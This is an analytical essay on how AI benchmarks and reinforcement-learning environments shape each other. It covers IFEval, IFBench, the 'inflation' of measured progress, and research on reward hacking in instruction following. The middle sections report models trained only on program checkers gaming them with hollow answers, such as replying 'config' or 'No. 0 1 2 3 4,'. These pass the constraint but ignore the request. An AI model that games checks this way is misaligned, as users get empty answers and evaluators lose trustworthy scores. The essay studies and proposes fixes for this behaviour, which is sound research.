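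The mix of domains is changing. Mathematics and coding came first and are still the most common, but one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Another founder had seen coding tasks move from ones like those in SWE-bench Verified toward environments with the tools engineers use at work, such as an issue tracker and a code editor. The main growth was in office workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making a pivot table. A founder said that laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that these workflows are both.

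That remark complicates the last step of the loop. If laboratories paid only to raise visible scores, they would have had little reason to look beyond the established benchmarks, and office work is worth money even without a public leaderboard. Grading still limits what they can buy, because unit tests don't reward better engineering decisions, as a researcher at a neolab observed.

### The market in 2026

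Investment has kept growing since the interviews. In July 2026, Bespoke Labs announced that it had raised $40 million for environments that both train and test agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). It simulates whole companies, including their codebases, support tickets, email and message threads. Its backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

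Halluminate, a nine-person company, carries out most of the loop itself. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that it tests models on financial work to find their weaknesses, then builds training environments to target them. In August it published a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymized private-equity deals, on which the best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. The models often left out required changes or relied on instructions that later messages had replaced. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five American closed-model laboratories are paying customers and that annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures.

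Wu also estimates that the environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. Like the revenue figure, this estimate comes from someone with an interest in steady demand, but it fits the interviewees' habit of retiring tasks that models have mostly learned. Benchmark designers also have to keep making harder tasks as models improve.

Shao gives two further signs of growth. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments. Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $43 million in March and agreed four months later to a takeover by Mercor, another data supplier.

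Estimates of total spending are much less reliable. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026, which would still be well below $1 billion. Both figures could be right, since one concerns a plan and the other covers signed contracts in only some domains. Wing VC led Bespoke Labs' latest funding round, so it has a financial interest in this market. Either amount is small compared with the cost of computing, which Barber and Denain put at a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

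### Karpathy's charge

Karpathy described the coupling as a reason to stop trusting benchmarks. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, posted on 19 December 2025, he argued that benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments", so they can be targeted with RLVR and with weaker methods based on synthetic data. He wrote that teams at laboratories "inevitably" build environments similar to the narrow sets of tasks that benchmarks cover, and that models then become especially good at those tasks. He called training on the test set "a new art form" and asked what it would look like to beat every benchmark and still not have general intelligence.

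Benchmarks can double as environments, as SWE-bench shows. Karpathy's claim about what laboratories do rests on his knowledge of the field, since he gives no documents or figures. The interviews partly support it. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, pays bounties for new ones, including some based on prominent benchmarks. But they also describe laboratories moving beyond the SWE-bench format toward more realistic work, which we wouldn't expect if scores were the only aim.

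One reply is that a good benchmark consists of tasks worth doing, so a developer who wants a useful model will train on tasks like them. People want software that can fix bugs in real projects, and it would be odd to avoid teaching a model to do so because a test of it exists. Burnham argues that if a benchmark's tasks come from a distribution people care about, success on them matters even if it extends no further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that reinforcement learning on tasks like SWE-bench's teaches exploration and planning as well as writing code. As a small piece of evidence for this, Pan and colleagues found that before training, their largest model got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Training made this less common, which is useful well beyond SWE-bench.

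Goel (2026) argues in *What Do Benchmarks Actually Measure?* that a test ends up measuring the simplest way to improve performance on it. If the simplest way to score higher on a repair benchmark is to get better at repairing software, training on similar tasks is harmless and even welcome. If it is easier to learn the quirks of the format or the grader, Karpathy's complaint applies. Which case applies can differ between benchmarks and can change once the easy improvements run out. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner blames incentives and poor methods for much of the gap between scores and usefulness, but denies that they make trustworthy evaluation impossible.

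Even legitimate training changes what a score is evidence for. A model that repairs bugs well without having trained on bug repair has probably picked up a broader ability, but if it has practiced on thousands of repairs, the same score is mainly evidence that the practice worked. Burnham is cautiously optimistic that models do generalize, though he says it is unclear how much of the apparent generality comes from developers adding more kinds of tasks to the training data.

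### What laboratories do not disclose

Frontier developers generally don't disclose the information needed to settle that: which environments a model trained in, how many tasks each contributed, which ones imitate public benchmarks, and whether the team used benchmark scores to choose among them. Barber and Denain describe the market as largely hidden from public view. They report that laboratories build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and that even vendors don't always know how customers use what they buy.

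Outsiders can determine how closely training and testing are linked in open projects such as SWE-Gym, which publishes its tasks and names the projects it excluded. For frontier models, they can be fairly confident that developers train on tasks in the same formats as public benchmarks, because vendors describe selling such tasks, but they can't tell how much of a particular score that training explains.

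## How instruction-following checks went from benchmark to reward

Frontier laboratories disclose little about how benchmarks and training rewards shape each other in their work, but the instruction-following case is almost entirely public. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published a benchmark of checkable instructions, trained models on its checks, replaced it with a harder benchmark, and then trained models on checks like the new ones. They also released many of the models and much of the data, which show what the training improved and what it damaged.

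### The 25 checks in IFEval

IFEval, from the paper *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid both the cost of human graders and the errors of model graders, so they left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone", on which people may disagree. They chose 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as using a set number of words or paragraphs, including or avoiding a keyword, using no commas, or writing the whole answer in capital letters.

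The benchmark has 541 prompts, each combining a request with one or more constraints. One prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with a limit of fewer than 487 words. The sample response correctly names John Gamgee, but a response of the same length with the wrong name would also pass.

Even checks this simple can give wrong results. If a model has to end an email with a certain postscript and puts it in bold, the formatting marks can make a plain text match fail. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of each response, made by keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can also pass responses that didn't follow the instruction, such as one that meets its word limit only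 after the program removes a line.

In the first results, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1%.

### From test to training data

Small models soon caught up. In March 2024, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gave a score of 48.5% for its 7-billion-parameter model, the second-best result in its size class. That figure averages four ways of scoring, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. By July 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025).

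Developers had been training models to do well on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many technical reports have a section on improving instruction following, usually by generating training data. They also note that the report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) attached IFEval's constraints to requests from an older training set, which gave them 14,973 prompts, and rewarded the model for meeting the constraints. The model was never trained on IFEval's prompts, but it practised the 25 types of constraint that the benchmark tests.

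That reward added little at first. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 72.8% on IFEval after learning to imitate good answers and 81.1% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. RLVR raised the score to 82.4%. Lambert and colleagues also chose the final version of this model by its results on MATH and IFEval, so the benchmark influenced selection as well as training. Some of their runs reached 84.8%, but those models tended to do worse on other tests.

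### IFBench and the question of overfitting

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tulu 3, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraints rather than the general skill of following instructions. They wrote 58 new constraints, some based on what users said they had tried, and kept only those that a Python function could easily check. The resulting benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts, most of which attach the new constraints to real, previously unreleased user requests. A model may have to include exactly five numbers, use twice as many statements as questions, or use only words whose length is a prime number.

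Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on the new benchmark. Pyatkin and colleagues read the gap between the two benchmarks as evidence of strong overfitting to IFEval. However, they also set out to make the new constraints challenging, which weakens that evidence. For example, writing only in words of prime length is harder than avoiding commas, even for someone who has practised neither. Separating overfitting from difficulty would require new constraints about as hard as the old ones.

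The IFBench paper also introduced IFTrain, a separate set of 29 constraints for training, and a training method called IF-RLVR. The method attaches several constraints to each request, rewards the model for each one it satisfies, and updates the model with GRPO. The paper applied it to the DPO checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
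| Tulu 3 after DPO (starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Starting point + IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Starting point + IF-RLVR and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The paper's introduction reports gains from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. Those baselines are scores for the finished Tulu 3, but training started from a different model. The 45.9 is probably a mistake, since the results tables consistently give 44.6 for the trained model and 45.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gains over the actual starting model were 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench.

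The IFBench gain is the more impressive of the two because the training included none of that benchmark's 58 constraints. Training on some checkable constraints evidently helps a model follow others. On constraints about individual words, such as the prime-length rule, the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

### What carried over to new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues tested how much scores depend on training with the test's own constraints. They trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less. Training on a constraint therefore helps mainly on tests that contain it. Models trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt also did better on both benchmarks than models trained with up to three, although prompts in both benchmarks contain at most three.

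A narrower experiment changed only the numbers in the constraints. For example, if the maximum number of sentences in the test prompts was between 1 and 20, the maximum in the training prompts was between 20 and 40. Models trained on these non-overlapping ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better. Some of the skill was therefore tied to particular values. This doesn't necessarily mean the models memorized those values, since a limit of 40 sentences gives a model little practice at being brief.

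Gains on IFEval can also be a poor guide to gains on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts and checks. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). They also trained the base model underlying Tulu 3 to reason before answering. It scored 4 points lower than the trained Tulu 3 model on IFEval but 9.5 points higher on IFBench.

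### Answers that satisfy only the constraint

The last column of the table shows that IF-RLVR lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5% to 21.3%. The score is an adjusted win rate, for which a language model compares responses to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other evaluations as slight. That is fair for the mathematics and knowledge tests, where scores fell by about 1 to 2 points, but not for AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate fell by more than a third.

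For example, one prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop, but the checks had no way to penalize this.

To remedy this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that satisfied at least some constraints gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench fell back to 30%, only 4.5 points above the starting model. The researchers call the loss in instruction following slight, though it removed most of the gain on new constraints. The runs with and without the reward model also differed in batch size and number of attempts per prompt, so the reward model may not account for all of the difference.

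Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, got better results by using programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to judge constraints on style and content. Starting from the Tulu 3 model before DPO, this training raised IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5% and AlpacaEval 2 from 7.9% to 22.0%. With the programs alone, IFEval reached 74.7%, partly because about 78% of the constraints in their data needed the reasoning model. The AlpacaEval gain shows that training on constraints doesn't have to make general answers worse. But the starting model had more room to improve than Pyatkin and colleagues' did, and a second model, which had already been trained to reason, fell from 16.6% to 15.5% on AlpacaEval.

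### The new benchmark's turn

Pyatkin and colleagues released training constraints, prompts and code together with IFBench, so anyone could start training for the new benchmark at once. The training data takes its type of checker from the test, but this time it includes none of the 58 test constraints. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that ranks models, now measures instruction following by IFBench scores alone.

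*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared constraint satisfaction, the usual IFBench score, with response quality, which that score leaves out. Hamish Ivison, a co-author, had also worked on Tulu 3 and IFBench. Response quality was a rating from 1 to 10 of how well the response answers the request, setting the constraint aside. For frontier models, the paper averaged the ratings of three model judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

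Their clearest example comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model gave a full explanation when the request came on its own, and the judges rated its quality 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That reply passed the check, but the judges rated its quality 2.00.

The example fits a pattern in which frontier models that satisfy constraints more often tend to give lower-quality responses. In a follow-up comparison, every model did well without the constraint. Adding it lowered quality, most of all for the models that satisfied constraints most often, so the pattern isn't due to those models being worse at answering questions.

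The correlation still doesn't show that training on checkers caused the problem. Frontier models differ in many other ways, and part of the drop may come from following the rules themselves. If every fifth word has to be French, a judge who considers only the original request will find an answer that follows the rule strange, while a model that ignores the rule can write a good one. We would expect some trade-off between the two scores even among models that had never trained on such checks.

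OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The two versions in each pair share the same earlier training, so they differ in far fewer ways than two frontier models do. But the RLVR stage also included other kinds of tasks, so the decline can't be attributed to the instruction checks alone.

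### Training on the checker alone

To isolate the cause, Yoon and colleagues trained models with only the checkers' reward. They used 95,373 of the prompts released with IFBench, whose constraints come from IFEval and IFTrain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each once with reasoning and once without, and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after DPO. Across these five settings, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality fell in every setting, and the average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96.

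Their breakdown of the results answers much of the objection that following constraints necessarily lowers quality. On prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, some of which may have been unavoidable. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times. The model could already satisfy the constraint on those prompts, and training replaced its way of doing so with a worse one. For example, one prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, sensible explanation that passed and scored 7 out of 10. After training, its entire response was the word "config", which also passed but scored 1.

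These ratings come from a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was instructed to reward depth and creativity and so may penalize short answers too heavily. That could exaggerate the decline, but it hardly explains answers like "config". The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to frontier models. The trained models were small, gave mediocre answers even before this training, and were trained only on constraints. A frontier developer would normally mix such tasks with others whose rewards depend on the content of the answer.

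### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the checker's reward leaves out. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The aim is to find the response that is most probable given both the request and the constraints:

P(*y* | *x*, *c*) = P(*c* | *x*, *y*) × P(*y* | *x*) ÷ P(*c* | *x*).

The denominator doesn't contain *y*, so it is the same for every response and can't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms of what remains turns the product into a sum:

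log P(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log P(*y* | *x*).

The first term concerns whether the response satisfies the constraints, and the checker substitutes for it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. If the request is to explain a function, this probability is very low for "config" and much higher for a normal explanation. Training with only the checker ignores the second term, so both responses earn the same reward.

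The original model can estimate the missing term because it assigns a probability to every token. Yoon and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the response so that long responses aren't penalized for their length. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, the average was −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%. After checker-only training, the model gave answers that the original model would almost never have given to the same requests, and the average fell to −5.91, or about 0.3%.

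An obvious fix, adding a bonus that grows with this likelihood, created a new form of reward hacking. The likelihood rose well above its original level, and the responses more than tripled in length and became repetitive, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. The derivation doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that a response should be probable given the request, and a model can assign a high probability to a bad answer.

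### CALIF

Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), proposed by Yoon and colleagues, rewards a response for being likely enough but withdraws the reward if it is too likely. Before training, the original model writes two reference responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. CALIF then scores how likely each response is given the request alone. The score for the response with the constraints sets the lower bound, and the score for the one without them sets the upper bound.

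If the bounds are −1.5 and −0.8, a new response that satisfies every constraint earns a reward of 1 before its likelihood score is considered. With a score of −5, it keeps the 1 but gets no bonus. With a score of −1.2, which is between the bounds, a 0.1 bonus brings the reward to 1.1. With a score of −0.5, it gets no reward, because a score above the upper bound suggests repetition or some other way of inflating the likelihood.

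GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If all 8 attempts pass and 4 of them earn the bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if 4 had passed and 4 had failed. This may be why CALIF preserved quality in tests with bonuses from 0.001 to 1.

Yoon and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning:

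| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker + simple likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the model went back to very short answers, and without the upper bound, its answers grew longer and worse. Strengthening the usual penalty for drifting from the original model could not replace the bounds, because when the penalty was large enough to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%.

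Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of the 18 points from checker-only training. The rest of the checker-only gain may have depended on hollow answers, or CALIF may restrict the model too much by holding it close to what it would have written before training.

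Evidence from other benchmarks favours CALIF. Yoon and colleagues tested the five models on three benchmarks that grade responses against detailed criteria, including some about content, and reported nine measures for each model. CALIF beat the original model in 40 of the 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14. CALIF also beat checker-only training in 41 of 45, and all four exceptions were on format, the measure closest to the training constraints. These results are better evidence than the quality ratings alone, because their criteria differ from those in the judge's general instructions.

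A model judge can also supply the missing part of the reward. When Yoon and colleagues tried this, response quality was usually higher than with CALIF, but the training judge had the same instructions as the evaluation judge. This is another instance of coupling, here with a model as the grader. They tried two judges in training, and CALIF did better than both on 10 of a wider set of 11 measures for Tulu 3 and on 7 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

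Recent training recipes combine program-based checks with model judges. *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from September 2026, includes a stage that trains on 14,000 prompts with Python-checked constraints and 13,000 conversations whose criteria are checked partly by programs and partly by a model judge. A response earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. This stage raised the IFEval score from 90.5% to 94.5% and the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%.

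Final responses also became shorter, which *Rufus-Air* attributes to rewarding only what a response must contain. When the developers added optional criteria, the model wrote long, redundant answers to cover as many as it could. Shorter answers can be a warning sign too, as "config" shows, so the change in length doesn't establish whether the responses improved. The rise in the AdvancedIF score from 45.5% to 62.9% during the same stage is more reassuring. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts and was one of the three benchmarks on which Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with checker-only training.

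## What it means for measured progress to be inflated

Training on instruction checks made models better at following constraints in general, but some of the rise in their scores came from practice on the test's own constraints, and some came from empty answers such as "config". People who call benchmark progress inflated may mean either of these problems, or they may mean that the scores are accurate but cover too little of the work people want AI to do. Evidence for one of these three claims is not evidence for the others.

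### Three meanings of "inflated"

A test-specific gain is a rise in score that comes from familiarity with a benchmark's items, templates or format and disappears on new ones. It can happen because a test only samples what it is meant to measure. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011), a book on educational testing, gives the example of a vocabulary test, which has room for only a few of the words in the language. An applicant who learned those words beforehand could get a high score with a small vocabulary. To detect a test-specific gain, researchers give a model new problems of the same kind and check whether its score drops.

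A proxy gap is the difference between satisfying the grader and doing the task well. New problems don't reveal it if the grader has the same weakness on them. For example, a model that has learned to pass incomplete unit tests will pass equally incomplete tests on a new project, so someone has to examine the code to find the gap. A proxy gap inflates measured progress only if it grows. If a benchmark overstated models' ability by 10 points both last year and this year, the measured gain is accurate even though both scores are too high.

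A composition gap is the overstatement of progress that results when an index gives gradable domains more weight than they have in the work people take it to represent. It can arise even if every score is correct. Suppose models have become much better at competition mathematics and slightly better at advising clients. An index of mathematics and coding tests will show a large and real gain, but people would be wrong to read it as the gain in AI's abilities generally.

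### A formula for the excess

A little algebra separates the composition gap from the errors in individual benchmarks. Divide work into domains, and for each domain *d* define four quantities:

- *g*_d is the true gain, or how much better models have become at the work
- *e*_d is the error in the measured gain, so the benchmark shows a gain of *g*_d + *e*_d
- *w*_d is the domain's weight in the index
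- *v*_d is the domain's share of real work

The error *e*_d includes both test-specific gain and any growth in the proxy gap. The index weights sum to 1, and so do the work shares. The two overall gains are then

index gain = Σ *w*_d(*g*_d + *e*_d)

work gain = Σ *v*_d *g*_d

and subtracting one from the other gives

index gain − work gain = Σ *w*_d *e*_d + Σ (*w*_d − *v*_d)*g*_d.

The sum containing *e*_d is the contribution of faulty measurement, and the sum containing *w*_d − *v*_d is the composition gap.

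A lopsided index doesn't necessarily have a composition gap. Because both sets of weights sum to 1, the differences *w*_d − *v*_d sum to zero, and so their average is zero. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the product of the averages is zero, so with *n* domains

Σ (*w*_d − *v*_d)*g*_d = *n* × Cov(*w*_d − *v*_d, *g*_d).

The covariance is positive if the domains that the index over-represents tend to gain the most. If every domain gains equally, the covariance is zero, and even a very unbalanced index gives the right overall gain. If the under-represented domains tend to gain more, the covariance is negative and the index understates progress.

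Coupling tends to make the covariance positive. Benchmark designers favour tasks with automatic graders, which raises *w*_d in those domains, and developers train on the same kinds of task, which raises *g*_d there. This can happen without anyone trying to win at benchmarks, because both groups are drawn to tasks that are easy to grade. Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a model didn't train on, reduces the covariance. If practice in mathematics also makes a model a better adviser, the gains become more even across domains and the gap shrinks.

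### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Domain | True gain | Error | Index weight | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Code | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Advisory work | 5 | – | 0 | 0.70 |

The benchmarks show gains of 40 in mathematics and 30 in code, so the index rises by 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 points. The gain in work is 0.05 × 35 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.70 × 5 = 10.25 points, which leaves an excess of 24.75. Errors in the benchmarks account for 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points of it. The composition gap accounts for the rest:

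0.45 × 35 + 0.25 × 20 − 0.70 × 5 = 17.25.

Perfect benchmarks would remove the 7.5 points and leave the 17.25. But if all three domains had a true gain of 20, the composition gap would be zero even with the same weights.

Suppose developers move some of their effort from advisory work to mathematics, so that mathematics gains 45 points and advisory work gains nothing. The index gain rises from 35 to 40, while the work gain falls from 10.25 to 7.25. A developer who judged the change by the index would consider it a success.

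### The same distinction in school testing

Education researchers drew a similar distinction to explain why results improve when schools are under pressure to raise them. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposes a way to tell meaningful gains from inflated ones and to classify forms of test preparation by their likely effects. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes a test as a composite of many elements. Each element has a test weight, which is how strongly it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw.

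Coaching concentrates on incidental features of the test. One preparation book told students to memorize common whole-number solutions to the Pythagorean theorem, such as 3:4:5, because test questions often used them. A student who does this can appear to understand the theorem without understanding it, which corresponds to an error *e*_d. Reallocation moves teaching time toward the topics that count most on the test, which creates a composition gap. Students may know those topics exactly as well as their answers suggest, but the total still overstates their knowledge of the subject because they know less about the rest.

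Koretz doesn't count shifting teaching time between subjects as inflation, because taking time from history to teach more mathematics doesn't make a mathematics score wrong. The same reasoning applies to a mathematics benchmark that people use only to judge mathematics, but not to one they use to judge AI progress as a whole, because mathematics is then one topic within a much larger subject.

Researchers have long disputed how much the pressure itself matters. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning from E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized testing, that what a widely used test measures "tends in itself to become the real objective of instruction". *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) argues that the design features that make tests reliable also give teachers opportunities to coach. Koretz considers inflation common and often very large, though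 he acknowledges that few studies have measured it. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, by Phelps, re-examined the research and found no evidence that high stakes cause inflation. If anything, it found more artificial gains on low-stakes tests. This dispute matters more for coaching than for the composition gap, which depends on where the effort goes, whatever the reason.

### Points have no common unit

The invented example treats a point in mathematics as equal to a point in advisory work, but benchmark scores have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a score of zero seldom means complete inability and 100% doesn't mean total mastery. The size of a gain therefore depends partly on which questions the designer chose. If a different test of advisory work showed the same improvement as 15 points instead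 of 5, the composition gap would fall from 17.25 to 10.25. The gap would close only if the test showed a gain of almost 30 points, so the gap's direction is more certain than its size.

A published index contains choices of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a 15% weight to AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects scored with Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Artificial Analysis fits a rating into the index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a model that gains 100 Elo points gains 5 percentage points on this component and 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the effect without changing the 15%. The 15% is a nominal weight, which Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and effective weights of composite accountability ratings*, define as the weight that the designers intend. A component's actual influence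 also depends on how widely its scores vary.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them. This makes results on different benchmarks comparable, but it doesn't show how much more useful a model becomes with each point. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. When it launched the index, for example, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

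Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software, but scales them to the same level as the general index. These scores can therefore show that a model is unusually good at one or the other for its general level. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports an example. The scores can't show whether models as a group have progressed more in mathematics than in software, which is what *g*_d would require.

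Human working time could also serve as a common unit. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in several domains, but at very different levels. If the horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 hours in one domain and from 1 minute to 4 minutes in another, both have doubled twice, so there is no composition gap when we count doublings. If we count minutes, the first has gained 180 and the second 3.

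METR's finding is evidence against a large composition gap in rates of improvement, at least among the domains it could measure. Those domains all had scored tasks, so the finding is much weaker evidence about work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

### Whose work counts, and who measures it

The work shares in the formula depend on what counts as work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with American data on 1,016 occupations. A language model matched the tasks in each benchmark to fields of work, and people who checked 90 examples agreed with it about 90% of the time. The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment.

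Some of the imbalance arises because much of the remaining work is physical, and a language model can't be expected to do it. But Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, and these fields had only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. Weighting by wages doesn't remove the mismatch, since management accounts for a large share of pay. The imbalance also extends to skills, as few of the tasks involved interacting with other people, although most jobs do.

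Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, including a preference for tasks with easily verifiable rewards. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations, such as the difficulty of obtaining confidential management records. Their figures describe the supply of benchmark tasks, not the weights in any particular index. They acknowledge that employment may understate the importance of programming, because software can do work in many other fields.

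Excluding physical jobs could shrink the composition gap without removing it. In the invented example, suppose the exclusion changes the work shares to 0.10 for mathematics, 0.40 for code and 0.50 for advisory work. The work gain then rises from 10.25 to 14 points, and the composition gap falls from 17.25 to 13.5 points.

The true gain in work without an automatic grader is the hardest quantity to measure, because people have to judge the work. If we know only that the gain in advisory work is between 0 and 20 points, the composition gap in the original example could be anywhere from 6.75 to 20.75 points. Better tests of mathematics and code would not narrow that range.

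### What a benchmark has to show

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they want to measure but can't observe directly, such as intelligence or personality. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support conclusions about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They examined how each benchmark's creators chose a task to represent a phenomenon, such as reasoning, how they scored it, and what they claimed from the scores.

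Their discussion of GSM8K shows how the evidence needed depends on the claim. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics questions, despite signs that exposure to its questions has raised scores. Its creators also present it as a test of reasoning, but the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well. Supporting this broader claim would require separating reasoning from those skills and showing how solving word problems relates to other kinds of reasoning. A claim about AI progress in general would need more evidence.

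Some of that evidence concerns whether the tasks cover everything important in the claim, which even a demanding test may not do. Bean and colleagues point out that contestants sit the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Success on it doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Other evidence concerns results outside the test, such as whether people who use the model for real work get better results when its scores are higher.

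Correlations between tests provide a further check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on the tests of every ability rise and fall together, the tests may be measuring something more general than the abilities they are named for.

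Epoch AI finds that models' scores are well correlated across benchmarks, and it uses a single scale because the benchmarks rank models similarly. This is the best argument for treating a benchmark index as a measure of general ability. But Epoch AI also cautions that the correlations are higher when the models span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a composition gap. Suppose that models gain 1 point in advisory work for every 7 they gain in mathematics. The two scores have a correlation of 1 and rank the models identically, yet a 35-point gain in mathematics comes with only a 5-point gain in advisory work. Correlations can justify using an index to rank models, but measuring how much progress AI has made also requires knowing the size of the gains in the other domains.

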